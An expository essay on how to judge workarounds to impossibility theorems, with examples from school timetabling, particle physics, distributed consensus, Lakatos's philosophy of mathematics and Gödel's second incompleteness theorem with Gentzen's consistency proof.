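# Judging the research value of partial solutions to impossibility results

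## What an impossibility theorem rules out and what a partial solution is

An impossibility theorem is a proof that nobody can reach a stated goal while meeting stated conditions. Some are ancient, such as the Greek proof that no fraction equals the square root of two. The best-known modern ones concern reasoning, voting, computing and learning, and include Gödel's theorems, Löb's theorem, Arrow's theorem, Rice's theorem and the no-free-lunch theorems. Physicists call them no-go theorems. nLab's *no-go theorem*, a short entry in an online reference work on mathematics and physics, defines one as a proof that an approach fails although it seems it should work. It adds that such theorems often reveal loopholes, because they depend on assumptions.

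Researchers who meet such a proof seldom abandon the goal. They loosen a condition and get part of what they wanted, while the theorem stays true. Such a result is a partial solution, or workaround. Some workarounds teach something about the problem that would be worth knowing even if nobody used them. Others only move the obstacle, into an assumption or into a task that someone else will have to do, and seem like progress mostly because people are checking where the obstacle used to be. How can one tell the two kinds apart?

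### Four requirements for a timetable

A small school teaches history, music and physics, and wants to print a timetable before the year begins. It makes four requirements:

- Full offer: all three courses run every day.
- Free choice: each pupil takes two of the three courses, any two, and the timetable has to work whatever the pupils choose.
- No clashes: no pupil ever has two classes at the same hour.
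- Mornings only: the school teaches at nine and at ten, and at no other time.

No timetable can fit three courses into two hours, let pupils choose freely among them, and guarantee that no pupil has two classes at once. Two of the courses, such as history and music, must share an hour, and a pupil who chose both would have two classes at once.

Larger theorems have the same structure, though their proofs are much harder. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) traces all of them back to a contradiction and sorts them into five groups: limits of deduction, limits of induction (learning from finite data), indistinguishability (different causes produce the same data), trade-offs, and intractability (an answer exists but would take too much computing). The timetable example is a trade-off. The survey also classifies Arrow's theorem as a trade-off, the theorems of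 Gödel, Löb and Rice as limits of deduction, and the no-free-lunch theorems as limits of induction.

The four requirements contradict each other only when taken together. Any three are easy to meet if the school drops the fourth by cancelling physics, forbidding pupils to combine history with music, accepting clashes, or teaching in the afternoon. So the proof gives no reason to blame free choice rather than the short day. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, makes the same point about physics, where choosing which ingredient to give up takes a further argument about how well supported each one was. Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, compare the conditions to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem shows that one setting fails to open it, and many other settings remain. The comparison is useful but a bit optimistic, because some conditions are harder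 to give up than others. A headteacher can drop "mornings only" by paying an afternoon's wages, whereas "no clashes" may be the whole reason for having a timetable.

### Kinds of workaround

The school has at least seven ways to go on.

- Drop a condition: it gives up "mornings only" and teaches physics at two in the afternoon.
- Weaken a condition: pupils may have clashes, but on no more than one day in three.
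- Restrict the cases covered: the timetable has to work only in years when nobody combines history with music.
- Allow chance or approximation: a draw each morning decides which two courses share an hour.
- Supply more information: pupils choose first, and the school prints the timetable afterwards.
- Change the mathematical framework: a course no longer has to sit at a single hour, so history can run twice.
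- Change the goal: the school gives up on a timetable and records its lessons, for pupils to watch when they like.

The boundaries between these are not sharp. Someone could say that the afternoon class weakens "mornings only" rather than removing it, and the choice of label matters little.

Suppose history runs twice, at nine and at ten, with music at nine and physics at ten. A pupil who takes history and music goes to history at ten, one who takes history and physics goes to history at nine, and one who takes music and physics never had a clash. All four requirements hold. The theorem still holds too, because its proof used a fifth, unstated condition, that each course meets at exactly one hour. Unstated conditions are common. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, a survey of impossibility proofs about computer networks, Lynch (1989) remarks that network designers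 take many of their assumptions for granted, and counts finding those assumptions as part of a theorist's job.

### Refutations and mistaken readings

A workaround leaves the theorem intact, but a refutation shows either a gap in its proof or a case that meets every condition, stated and unstated, and still achieves the goal. Conjectured impossibilities are refuted more often than proved ones. Lynch and her colleagues tried to prove that *n* computer processes, taking turns at a shared resource with none waiting forever, need a shared memory cell that can hold at least *n* different values. Fewer values seemed very unlikely to suffice, because there would be too few for each process to record its own presence. The reasons the proof attempt failed led the group to a complicated algorithm that needs only about *n*/2 values under the same conditions, which refuted the conjecture.

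In other cases the mathematics is correct, but people think it rules out more than it does. In 1932 John von Neumann published what he took to be a proof that quantum mechanics could not be completed with hidden variables, meaning a fuller description underneath the probabilities. Dardashti traces the proof's reception over eight decades. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of its assumptions amounted to the conclusion. Two physicists who did not know of her objection still called von Neumann's answer decisive in 1963. In 1966 John Bell showed that the formal proof does not justify the informal conclusion physicists had drawn from it, and hidden-variable theories do exist. But Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that Bell had misconstrued von Neumann's claim and that the theorem does establish something important.

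In the school example, the same mistake would be to claim that "three courses cannot fit into two hours", when the double history class shows that they can. Whether that class counts as a workaround or as correcting a misreading depends on what people thought the theorem ruled out, and in real cases this can be hard to settle.

An impossibility theorem can also be true for a silly reason. In Lynch's example, a specification requires a system to always grant a resource on request but omits the requirement that the previous user return it, which makes the goal impossible. Adding the missing requirement makes the goal achievable, but this only corrects the specification and hardly counts as a discovery about the system.

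### Theories, procedures and worst cases

Anyone can check the timetable proof by eye, but theorems about reasoning itself require an exact definition of proof. A formal theory is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference, explicit enough that a machine can check whether a given series of formulas is a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that consistency matters because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, so its proofs are worthless as evidence. The school's four requirements and the unlisted fifth, written as axioms, form an inconsistent theory.

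Some theories can express facts about their own proofs. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can do so because logicians assign a code number to every formula and proof, which turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. In the usual notation, used in the same encyclopedia's *Provability Logic*, □x is the statement, made inside a theory, that the theory proves x. This is easy to confuse with x itself, but "seven is prime" is a claim about a number, whereas □(seven is prime) is a claim that a proof exists. An outsider who trusts the theory will infer x from □x, but whether the theory itself can justify that step is a separate question.

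A computable procedure is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement and that always ends in an answer. Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed exact definitions of computability in the 1930s, which turned out to be equivalent. For example, suppose a school knows which courses its pupils have chosen and wants to fit them into two hours, nine and ten, so that no pupil has two courses at once. It puts one course at nine, then every course that shares a pupil with it at ten, then every course that shares a pupil with any of those at nine, and so on. If some courses remain, it starts again with one of them. If these steps ever assign a course to both hours, no timetable exists. This procedure works for any number of courses, but some precise questions have no such procedure. For some of them, a machine can list the "yes" cases one after another, but no machine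 can decide every case.

A requirement can also be worst-case, meaning it has to hold in every possible case, or typical-case, meaning it has to hold only in most of the cases that actually come up. Free choice is a worst-case requirement, since a single pupil whose subjects clash is enough to violate it. Suppose that in nineteen years out of twenty nobody combines history with music. A timetable that puts both at nine then works in a typical year, which is probably good enough for a school, but it still fails the requirement. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that safety researchers look for worst-case guarantees and model the environment as an ideal adversary who will find a case that fails if there is one.

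### Relocated difficulty and structural gain

A workaround relocates the difficulty when the original obstacle reappears in the workaround's assumptions or in the part of the problem it leaves unsolved. It brings a structural gain when it produces knowledge that applies beyond the workaround itself, such as an exact boundary between possible and impossible, a classification, or a reusable method.

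Suppose the school lets pupils choose their courses first. If no pupil takes both history and music, those two courses can share nine o'clock and the timetable works. If every pair of courses has a pupil in common, the old proof applies unchanged. The difficulty therefore remains, but whether it arises now depends on what the pupils choose. The exercise is still useful because it shows that, with three courses, two hours suffice if and only if some pair of courses has no pupil in common.

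This extends to any number of courses. If each course is drawn as a dot, and a line joins two dots whenever some pupil takes both courses, then two hours suffice exactly when the drawing contains no closed loop with an odd number of dots. The hours have to alternate between nine and ten around any loop, so in an odd loop the last course gets the same hour as the first, even though a line joins them. Where no such loop exists, the placing procedure never assigns a course to both hours. The same boundary applies to every school and to many problems unrelated to schools. According to the blog post *no go theorems* (2013), it is crucial to determine exactly how far a new barrier extends. Laudisa (2013), in *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, likewise thinks that negative results should matter because they clarify a theory's structure and its boundaries.

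Weakening "no clashes" gives a numerical boundary. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the shares of days on which each of the three pairs of courses clashes. Some pair shares an hour every day, so *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 1, and the largest of the three is at least 1/3. Rotating the clash from pair to pair reaches exactly 1/3. A random daily draw does no better, since the same inequality holds for probabilities. So if the other requirements are kept, some pair must clash at least one day in three. With six courses in two hours, the same count gives two days in five.

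The double history class requires a fourth lesson a day. If the history teacher has a free hour, the difficulty is gone. If not, a shortage of staff has replaced the shortage of hours. It is fine for a workaround to replace one problem with another that someone can solve. A workaround is suspicious when its new assumption is about as hard to secure as the original goal.

One workaround can show both features, as a case from Lynch's survey does. Lynch, Yishay Mansour and Alan Fekete studied how to deliver messages reliably over a channel that may lose packets. They proved this impossible for protocols that use a finite set of packet labels and, in the best case, send no more than a fixed number of packets per message. In the proof, the channel holds some packets back while it goes on delivering messages, then releases them so that the receiver expects a message that nobody sent. The limit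 on packets looked like a technicality. Then, while Lynch's group was trying to prove that no protocol could work even without the limit, Hagit Attiya and three colleagues devised one that did, using finitely many labels. Each later message needs more packets, so the difficulty has moved into delay, which grows without bound. But the protocol showed theorists that the packet limit was one of the conditions the impossibility depended on.

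Lynch calls this a counterexample algorithm, and complains that people unfairly criticize such algorithms as impractical. A solution can have research value without practical value, or the reverse. Scheduling physics at two in the afternoon, for example, solves the school's problem but adds nothing to what is known about timetables. Lynch also observes that engineers often carry on after an impossibility proof because their goals are flexible and they can settle for a system that works with high enough probability, and that the theorem's main effect may be to make them state more clearly what the system does.

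The purpose behind the goal also matters. Cuffaro (2015) argues in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective* that some theorems that are striking in debates about the foundations of quantum mechanics have no force when the question is what physical systems one could build to reproduce quantum statistics by classical means.

Physicists have found workarounds of both sorts for Haag's theorem in quantum field theory. The theorem shows that the interaction picture, a standard technique for predicting how particles scatter, conflicts with basic assumptions of that theory. In everyday calculations, physicists avoid the conflict by adding cut-offs, which break the exact relativistic symmetry that the proof needs. Freeborn and colleagues see more to learn in a later formalism that weakens the required link between interacting particles and free ones. The two descriptions no longer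 have to converge, but only to give the same scattering amplitudes, which are all that physicists need to compute the probability of each outcome.

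## Proposed tests for judging a workaround

There is no agreed procedure for telling a structural gain from a relocated difficulty. But philosophers of physics, computer scientists and the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos have all written about how people should respond to an unfavourable proof or counterexample, and each view suggests a test for particular cases.

### Which part of the proof gives way

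Dardashti divides a no-go theorem into five elements: the goal, the physical assumptions from which the proof starts, the background assumptions, the framework, and the mathematics (the structure that represents the physics and the methods of derivation). Background assumptions are well-supported facts that the proof does not use but that its result may contradict. The framework is the setting of the proof, which may be pure mathematics, a particular physical theory or a model. Anyone who accepts the proof has to reject at least one of the five elements.

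Rejecting the goal ends the research programme. Rejecting a physical or background assumption is a claim about the world, which evidence may support or undermine. Rejecting the framework or the mathematical structure only means trying another one, since it makes little sense to call a kind of algebra "impossible". Physicists have good evidence that energy is conserved, but hardly any evidence could show that a single kind of algebra is the right one for representing symmetries. Since people rarely have strong grounds for every element, Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are best read at first as "go theorems", or guides to what to try next.

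His main example comes from particle physics in the 1960s. Physicists knew of two kinds of symmetry. External symmetries are changes of position, direction or velocity that leave the laws of physics the same. Internal symmetries leave space and time unchanged and exchange kinds of particle, such as protons and neutrons, which respond equally to the strong nuclear force. Physicists could always put the two kinds side by side so that neither affected the other, but they wanted a real combination, in which the order of the operations matters.

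Physicists had two reasons to look for a link between internal symmetries and the symmetries of space and time. First, protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass, but their masses should be equal if exchanging them has nothing to do with shifts in space and time. A link between the two kinds of symmetry might explain the difference. Second, physicists hoped to unify more particles. A known internal symmetry grouped particles with different charges but the same spin. Spin is a spacetime property, so a combined symmetry might also group particles with different spins. A scheme called SU(6) did this for slow particles, but attempts to extend it to full relativity failed.

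In 1964 McGlinn proved that the combination is trivial if the larger algebra contains only the two original sets of operations and the internal ones are independent of rotations and changes of velocity. His first assumption looked too strong, so in 1965 O'Raifeartaigh allowed any larger algebra of finite size. He found that real combinations exist mathematically, but argued that they make no physical sense. One, for example, needs more than four dimensions of space and time. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula dropped the limit on size and covered any number of particles. They assumed, among other things, that only finitely many kinds of particle lie below any given mass, and that particles scatter off each other at almost all energies. They called another of their conditions "both technical and ugly". They too found that only the trivial combination is possible, and most work on the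 problem stopped.

Within seven years, three groups had found a non-trivial combination. Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman in Moscow seem to have been looking for a higher symmetry that would explain why the weak nuclear force treats left and right differently. Volkov and Akulov in Kharkov wanted to describe the neutrino as a special type of massless particle. Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino were extending a two-dimensional theory to four dimensions. None of the groups was trying to get around the Coleman-Mandula theorem, and none of their original papers mentioned it.

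All three groups had used a graded Lie algebra without explicitly realising it. An ordinary Lie algebra relates symmetry operations *A* and *B* through the difference *AB* − *BA*. A graded one also contains operations related through the sum *AB* + *BA*. Coleman and Mandula had assumed ordinary Lie algebras without listing this among their conditions. Their theorem is still true, but it does not cover the new combination, which physicists call supersymmetry.

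The story supports Dardashti's claim that the mathematical structure deserves more suspicion than it gets. Mathematicians had introduced graded Lie algebras in the mid-1950s, about a decade before the theorem. But the theorem is an odd example of a "go theorem", because it did not lead anyone to supersymmetry and, as far as one can tell, mainly stopped people from looking. Wess and Zumino noticed the connection afterwards and put it in a footnote to a second paper.

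The same fact does support the workaround, because people who were not trying to evade a theorem cannot have chosen their mathematics in order to evade it. Graded Lie algebras are also more general than ordinary ones, so the new work assumed less than the old. Together, these points are a very strong independent justification for changing the condition.

Dardashti's examples are largely selected for success, since each involves a theorem that somebody got round. Besides supersymmetry and von Neumann's proof, he mentions a theorem that certain particles cannot be simulated on a grid, which physicists evaded by giving the grid an extra dimension, and a theorem that gravitons cannot be composite particles, to which several theories now provide counterexamples. We cannot learn from such a list how often these searches succeed, because it leaves out the theorems that people attacked without success.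 Even in his main example, three years of weakening the assumptions led only to stronger impossibility theorems. Freeborn and colleagues point to Bell's theorem, which most people agree undercuts nearly any search for a hidden-variable theory without faster-than-light influences.

Dardashti relies less on the examples, however, than on the logical point that a contradiction does not show which element is wrong. He also accepts that the impossibility becomes more credible if people try other structures and meet new no-go theorems. That seems right, but it means that the qualifier "at first" matters a great deal, and that optimism should fade as failed attempts accumulate.

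### What the goal was for

Freeborn and colleagues contrast two ways to read a no-go theorem. On the "what-not" reading, the theorem forces people to give up either the goal or an assumption that nobody wants to lose. On the "how-to" reading, it helps people find changes worth trying. Unlike Coleman and Mandula's theorem, Haag's theorem has sometimes worked this way. The physicists Kastner and Seidewitz each used it explicitly to motivate a new approach to quantum field theory.

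The how-to reading works best when the formal goal that a theorem rules out differs from the purpose people had in mind. The two are almost the same for Bell's theorem, because a replacement for quantum mechanics has to match its predictions. They differ much more for Arrow's theorem. For instance, the US Forest Service needed a land-use plan that the parties would accept as fair, which did not require a procedure that met all of Arrow's conditions. Reaching the formal goal may therefore be neither necessary nor sufficient for achieving the purpose.

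This is a good point, but it is easy to abuse. If people can redescribe the purpose after seeing the proof, they can present any failure as a success. The purpose therefore has to be something people wanted before the theorem was proved.

This condition holds for the consensus problem in computer networks, where several machines have to agree, for example on whether to record a transaction in a database or discard it. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, studied a minimal version of the task. Each machine starts with a 0 or a 1. No two machines may decide differently, both decisions must be possible, and at least one machine must eventually decide. Every message arrives correctly and exactly once, but with no limit on the delay. The machines follow fixed rules, may run at any speed and have no synchronised clocks. One of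 them may stop for good, and the others cannot tell a stopped machine from a slow one. No set of rules can guarantee a decision under these conditions.

The proof has two steps. Call a situation open if both decisions are still possible.

1. Some starting situation is open. Suppose that none were. Take a start that leads to 0 and change the machines' values one by one until you reach a start that leads to 1. Somewhere along the way, changing one machine's value flips the outcome. But that machine might stop before it does anything, and the others would then behave identically in both cases.
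2. From any open situation, the network can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some other steps, and still leave the situation open. If it could not, there would be a point at which one machine's next steps settle the outcome either way. That machine might stop right there, and the others would have to decide without it, even though it could still wake up and settle the matter differently.

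Repeating the second step delivers every message but never produces a decision. No machine stops in this endless run, but the rules have to allow for one stopping, and that is enough to prevent a guarantee. Harvard's course notes, *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility*, explain that the theorem rules out an algorithm that copes with every possible failure, though an algorithm may still cope with some.

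Designers had the kind of slack that Lynch describes, because they wanted databases that agree in practice. One group learned that the guarantee they thought their system provided was impossible, and continued with a more careful claim. Theorists found two main ways around the result. Ben-Or, and later Rabin, let the machines make random choices. Their algorithms never produce conflicting decisions, and although they could conceivably run forever, the probability of that is zero. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer used timing instead. Their algorithms finish when the network is working well, but may not finish if messages take longer than some limit.

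Randomness does not always help this much. If one of three machines may send false messages, no fixed rules can guarantee agreement, even when messages arrive on time. Karlin and Yao showed that random choices cannot raise the probability of agreement above 2/3. Allowing random choices therefore cannot be judged as a workaround in general, because it almost removes one obstacle but only weakens the other.

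Later work showed much more precisely what solving the original problem requires. Fischer and colleagues had already shown that agreement is possible if a majority of the machines work and any dead ones were dead from the start, so the impossibility comes from machines that stop midway. A failure detector is a component that guesses which machines have stopped. Chandra and Toueg (1996) showed that consensus is possible even with detectors that make infinitely many mistakes. Chandra, Hadzilacos and Toueg (1996), in *The Weakest Failure Detector for Solving Consensus*, then identified the least information a detector must provide to make consensus possible when most machines keep working. Roughly, some working machine must eventually suspect each stopped machine permanently, and there must be at least one working machine that the others eventually stop suspecting.

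The obstacle has come back, since building such a detector in a network with no limits on delay would contradict the original theorem. But designers now know what else they need, and the timing of real networks is often regular enough to supply it. As with Attiya's message protocol, moving the difficulty brought a structural gain, which here is knowing exactly how large the difficulty is.

### Redefining the problem or learning from the proof

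*Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) uses a classroom dialogue to study people who are attached to a theorem and then meet a counterexample. The theorem is Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. It states that *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube, for instance, gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher presents a proof that goes back to the mathematician Cauchy, in which one imagines that the surface is thin rubber, cuts out one face, stretches the rest flat, and counts on the flat drawing. A pupil objects that a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 4, and later that a picture frame gives 0.

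Another pupil, Delta, replies that the hollow cube is not a real polyhedron, and changes the definition to exclude it. When new counterexamples appear, he changes the definition again. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. One pupil sarcastically suggests that Delta should just define a polyhedron as something that obeys the formula. According to a footnote, a mathematician called Baltzer had more or less proposed this in 1860. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* ends with the teacher rejecting the method as always ad hoc, since it can dispose of any counterexample.

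In the next instalment a pupil called Beta tries exception-barring, which means he accepts the counterexamples and restricts the formula to solids without cavities or tunnels. The teacher names another exception and asks how Beta could know that his list was complete. Beta then retreats to convex solids, which have no dents or holes. This is safer, but it may exclude too much, because many non-convex solids also obey the formula. Beta also picked his boundary without looking at the proof, so he doesn't know why it should lie there.

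Lakatos prefers to find the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks and make that step a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube and the picture frame both break the first step, because they still cannot be stretched flat after losing a face. The improved theorem covers the polyhedra that can. Gregory Currie describes how the premises of the proof become the conditions of a "proof-generated theorem". *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) notes that sometimes nobody had stated the broken step until the counterexample exposed it. The same thing happened with Coleman and Mandula's assumption of ordinary Lie algebras.

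An impossibility proof gives a counterexample to the hope that something always works. People can respond by declaring that the counterexample does not count, by retreating to cases that are obviously safe, or by finding the assumption the proof depends on and changing only that. Failure detectors are an example of the last approach, since the proof they work around assumes that nobody can tell a stopped machine from a slow one.

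Even the best of these methods can leave a theorem that covers too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* warns that adding conditions narrows a theorem, and that the process could end in the empty statement that the formula holds wherever it holds. For instance, excluding every solid with a tunnel also excludes a cube with a square hole drilled through it, for which *V* − *E* + *F* is still 2. A general relation between *V*, *E* and *F* that covers all polyhedra would be better.

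Lakatos later applied a similar idea to whole research programmes. A programme is progressive if its successive theories predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, as when Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. It is degenerating if it makes no new predictions or if they keep failing. Mathematical work does not predict observations, so Lakatos used another standard to judge the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory of evidence. Carnap began by asking how facts can partly confirm scientific theories, and in Lakatos's view ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. By that standard, changing the problem is fine if the new one is more interesting. In the worst case, researchers solve only problems they created while working on the original one.

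That is a serious charge against many workarounds, but it is hard to know when to make it. In 1974 Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the programme that attributed group differences in IQ scores to environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later Flynn reported large rises in scores from one generation to the next, which heredity could not explain, and the programme moved ahead. Lakatos's theory allows a degenerating programme to recover, so this case does not refute it, but a judgment that nothing has come of a workaround applies only to the date when it is made.

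### Fatal flaws and subproblems

People working on AI safety often have to make this judgement without a theorem. Someone proposes a method, someone else finds a problem with it, and people disagree about whether the problem is a fatal flaw or a subproblem that still needs solving. Paul Christiano, for example, proposed iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person works with several copies of an AI system, a new system learns to imitate the whole team, and the process repeats. Critics found ways this could fail in the worst case. Christiano thought for a while that these problems could be solved, but Eliezer Yudkowsky did not. So far nobody has turned the proposal into a worst-case solution, so Yudkowsky seems to have been right.

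The pessimist does not necessarily win in most cases. How long someone spends trying to fix an idea is weak evidence of its merit. Some people probably give up on an idea after failing to fix it for an hour, and others defend one that they have failed to fix for a year. It is easier to reject other people's ideas than one's own, and it is painful to stop after a year of work.

Part of the disagreement is about what the method is for. In AI safety via debate, two systems argue in front of a human judge, and one worry is that people cannot follow arguments about sufficiently difficult matters. This may be fatal if debate has to work for systems far more capable than any human, but much less serious if it only has to work for systems of intermediate ability. People also disagree because the field has few obstructions that are clear, widely accepted and able to defeat many proposals at once.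 An impossibility theorem is at least clear. The flaw is probably fatal if the proof still applies after every repair anyone can suggest, but a repair that breaks a step of the proof gives researchers something to work on.

Impossibility theorems can also make people give up too early. Some conclude from Rice's theorem or the no-free-lunch theorems that a task is hopeless, when real instances of the task have structure that the theorem does not account for. It helps to require success only where an extra assumption holds, because this weakens one of the original conditions. Simply adding the assumption, as people usually advise, would leave the contradiction between the original conditions in place. It is hard to find an assumption that makes the problem solvable without excluding everything of interest, and one can easily end up with a solution that nobody needs.

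### Four tests

The following questions assume that we know what the goal was for. A workaround may pass some of them and fail others.

- **Is the new assumption independently plausible?** There should be some reason to accept it apart from the fact that it gets round the theorem. It helps if people had already adopted it for other purposes, or if it is weaker than the condition it replaces.
- **Does the obstacle return inside it?** Suppose that someone set out to make the assumption true. If they would first have to do what the theorem forbids, the difficulty has only moved. One then has to ask whether it is easier to deal with in its new place.
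- **Is the boundary now exact?** Showing that a condition is enough to reach the goal is half of the work. The other half is a proof that nothing weaker would do.
- **Does the work yield results outside its original problem?** These should be results that would interest someone who had never heard of the theorem. A "no" soon after publication counts for much less than a "no" after decades of work.

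## Gödel's second theorem: consistency proofs from outside the theory

In the early 1920s David Hilbert set out to end a dispute about infinity. L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl objected to proofs that treat an infinite collection as a finished whole. Hilbert wanted to keep these proofs and justify them in a way his critics would have to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, he planned to write all of mathematics as a formal theory and then prove that theory consistent by "finitary" means. Finitary reasoning is about concrete signs, such as rows of strokes, and operations anyone can carry out on them. A formal proof is also a finite row of signs, so "this is not a proof of a contradiction" is a finitary claim even when the proof is about infinite sets.

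Zach (2026) works through Hilbert's preferred method in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*. The method expresses "there is a number with property *A*" using a term that stands for the least such number. Suppose a proof of a false equation contains just one of these terms. We first replace the term with 0 throughout, which turns the axioms about it into statements about particular numbers that we can check. If one of these statements is false, it gives us a number that has the property, so we find the least such number and use it instead of 0. The axioms are then all true, so they cannot lead to a false equation.

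But a proof can contain many nested terms, and correcting one guess may spoil another. A consistency proof by this method therefore has to show that the corrections always end. In 1928 Hilbert wrongly announced that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had established the consistency of number theory. Von Neumann later found a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure.

### What the theorem rules out

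Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to any consistent theory *T* that has computably recognisable axioms and contains enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about its own proofs. Peano arithmetic (PA) contains more than enough arithmetic for this. Let Con(*T*) be the sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in *T*", or ¬□(0 = 1) for short. The theorem states that *T* does not prove Con(*T*).

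*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) lists the three facts about □ that the usual proof needs. First, if *T* proves *x*, then *T* proves □*x*. Second, *T* proves that □(*x* → *y*) and □*x* together imply □*y*. Third, *T* proves that □*x* implies □□*x*. Gödel also showed how to build a sentence *G* that *T* proves equivalent to ¬□*G*, so *G* amounts to "*T* does not prove *G*".

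1. Suppose *T* proves *G*. Then it proves □*G*, and it also proves ¬□*G*, because that is equivalent to *G*. So *T* is inconsistent.
2. The three facts are enough to carry out step 1 inside *T*. So *T* proves that Con(*T*) implies ¬□*G*, which means that Con(*T*) implies *G*.
3. If *T* proved Con(*T*), it would therefore prove *G*, and by step 1 it would be inconsistent.

Löb's theorem later extended this from 0 = 1 to every statement.

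Whether *T* can prove its own consistency depends on how one expresses consistency. Grobner gives the example of someone who redefines "provable" as "provable and different from 0 = 1", which is a clear case of monster-barring. *T* then easily proves that 0 = 1 is not "provable", but the new notion breaks the rules for □, and we learn nothing about *T*.

A proof in *T* of its own consistency would not show that *T* is consistent, since an inconsistent theory would prove that too. The theorem damaged Hilbert's plan indirectly. He wanted to use a small, safe part of mathematics to prove the whole consistent. If PA cannot prove its own consistency, no part of PA can either, and proving set theory consistent is further out of reach still. This argument assumes that PA contains all finitary reasoning, which most people accepted. Hilbert insisted in 1934 that the theorem only meant that the finitary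 standpoint had to be used more sharply.

### Gentzen's longer induction

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent by adding one principle from outside it. The principle concerns ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2, ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The ordinal ε₀ is the limit of the sequence ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, and is the smallest ordinal α for which ω^α = α. Every ordinal below ε₀ has a finite name built from 0 using addition and powers of ω, and a computer program can determine which of two names stands for the larger ordinal.

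Induction up to ε₀ states that if a property holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every ordinal below ε₀. For properties that a machine can check, this means that no computable sequence of ordinals below ε₀ goes down forever. This is easy to see for small ordinals, such as those of the form ω·*a* + *b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. We can lower *b* only finitely often before we have to lower *a*. Each time we lower *a*, we may choose a new *b* as large as we like, but it is still finite, and we can lower *a* only finitely often. Taller towers of ω need the same idea applied repeatedly.

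*Goodstein revisited* (2014) describes the two procedures Gentzen used. One assigns an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA, and the other simplifies proofs so that each step lowers the ordinal. If PA had a proof of a contradiction, we could simplify it forever, and the ordinals would go down forever. The argument is finitary except for the claim that these ordinals cannot go down forever. The finitary part needs only primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a theory of step-by-step calculations with whole numbers that many logicians treat as the exact version of finitary reasoning.

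The obvious objection is that the new assumption is as doubtful as the conclusion. Someone who worries about induction over the whole numbers has no clear reason to accept induction over a much longer series. Anyone who accepts the infinite set of whole numbers already has a simpler proof, since the axioms of PA are true of that set and true axioms do not contradict each other. Zach concludes that the consistency proof brings the infinite back "through a back door". PA cannot prove the assumption, because it would then prove its own consistency. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) adds that such a proof requires new axioms, which are also incomplete.

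A partial answer is that neither PA nor the theory Gentzen used to prove it consistent contains the other. PA allows induction for every statement that can be written in arithmetic, however many times it alternates "for all" and "there is". Gentzen's theory allows induction along a longer series, but only for properties that a machine can check. This might help someone whose doubts are mainly about the complicated properties, but it is unlikely to have converted many people who seriously doubted arithmetic.

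Gentzen's proof therefore mostly moved the doubt from PA's consistency to induction up to ε₀. But it also made the doubt measurable, because ε₀ is the smallest ordinal for which PA can't prove induction. Gentzen showed that PA proves induction up to every smaller ordinal. The lecture notes *Unprovability in Mathematics* (2021) explain why PA stops at ε₀. Each time the tower of ωs gets one ω taller, PA has to apply induction to a more complicated statement. A single proof contains only finitely many statements, so it can handle a tower of any given height but not towers of every height.

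The same ordinal also determines which computable functions are provably total in PA, meaning that PA proves the computation ends for every input. Let *F*₀(*x*) = *x* + 1, and let each later function apply the previous one *x* + 1 times, starting from *x*. Then *F*₁(*x*) = 2*x* + 1, *F*₂ grows exponentially, and *F*₃ grows like a tower of exponents. Let *F*_ω(*x*) = *F*ₓ(*x*), and continue in a similar way through the ordinals. PA proves *F*_α total for every α below ε₀, and for any function that PA proves total, some *F*_α in this range eventually outgrows it. So PA cannot prove *F*_ε₀ total. *Logic in Mathematics and Computer Science* (2024) traces this kind of classification to work by Georg Kreisel in 1952.

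Goodstein's theorem shows what this means for a question that does not mention proofs. Write a number in base 2, including the exponents. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in base 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3 we get 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4 we get 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the sequence continues for a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. To see why, put ω in place of the base:

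| Number | Written in its base | With ω in place of the base |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |

Changing the base leaves the ordinal unchanged, and subtracting 1 lowers it, so the sequence must stop. PA proves that the sequence stops for each starting number separately. But the number of steps grows faster than any function PA proves total, so PA cannot prove that the sequence stops for all starting numbers at once.

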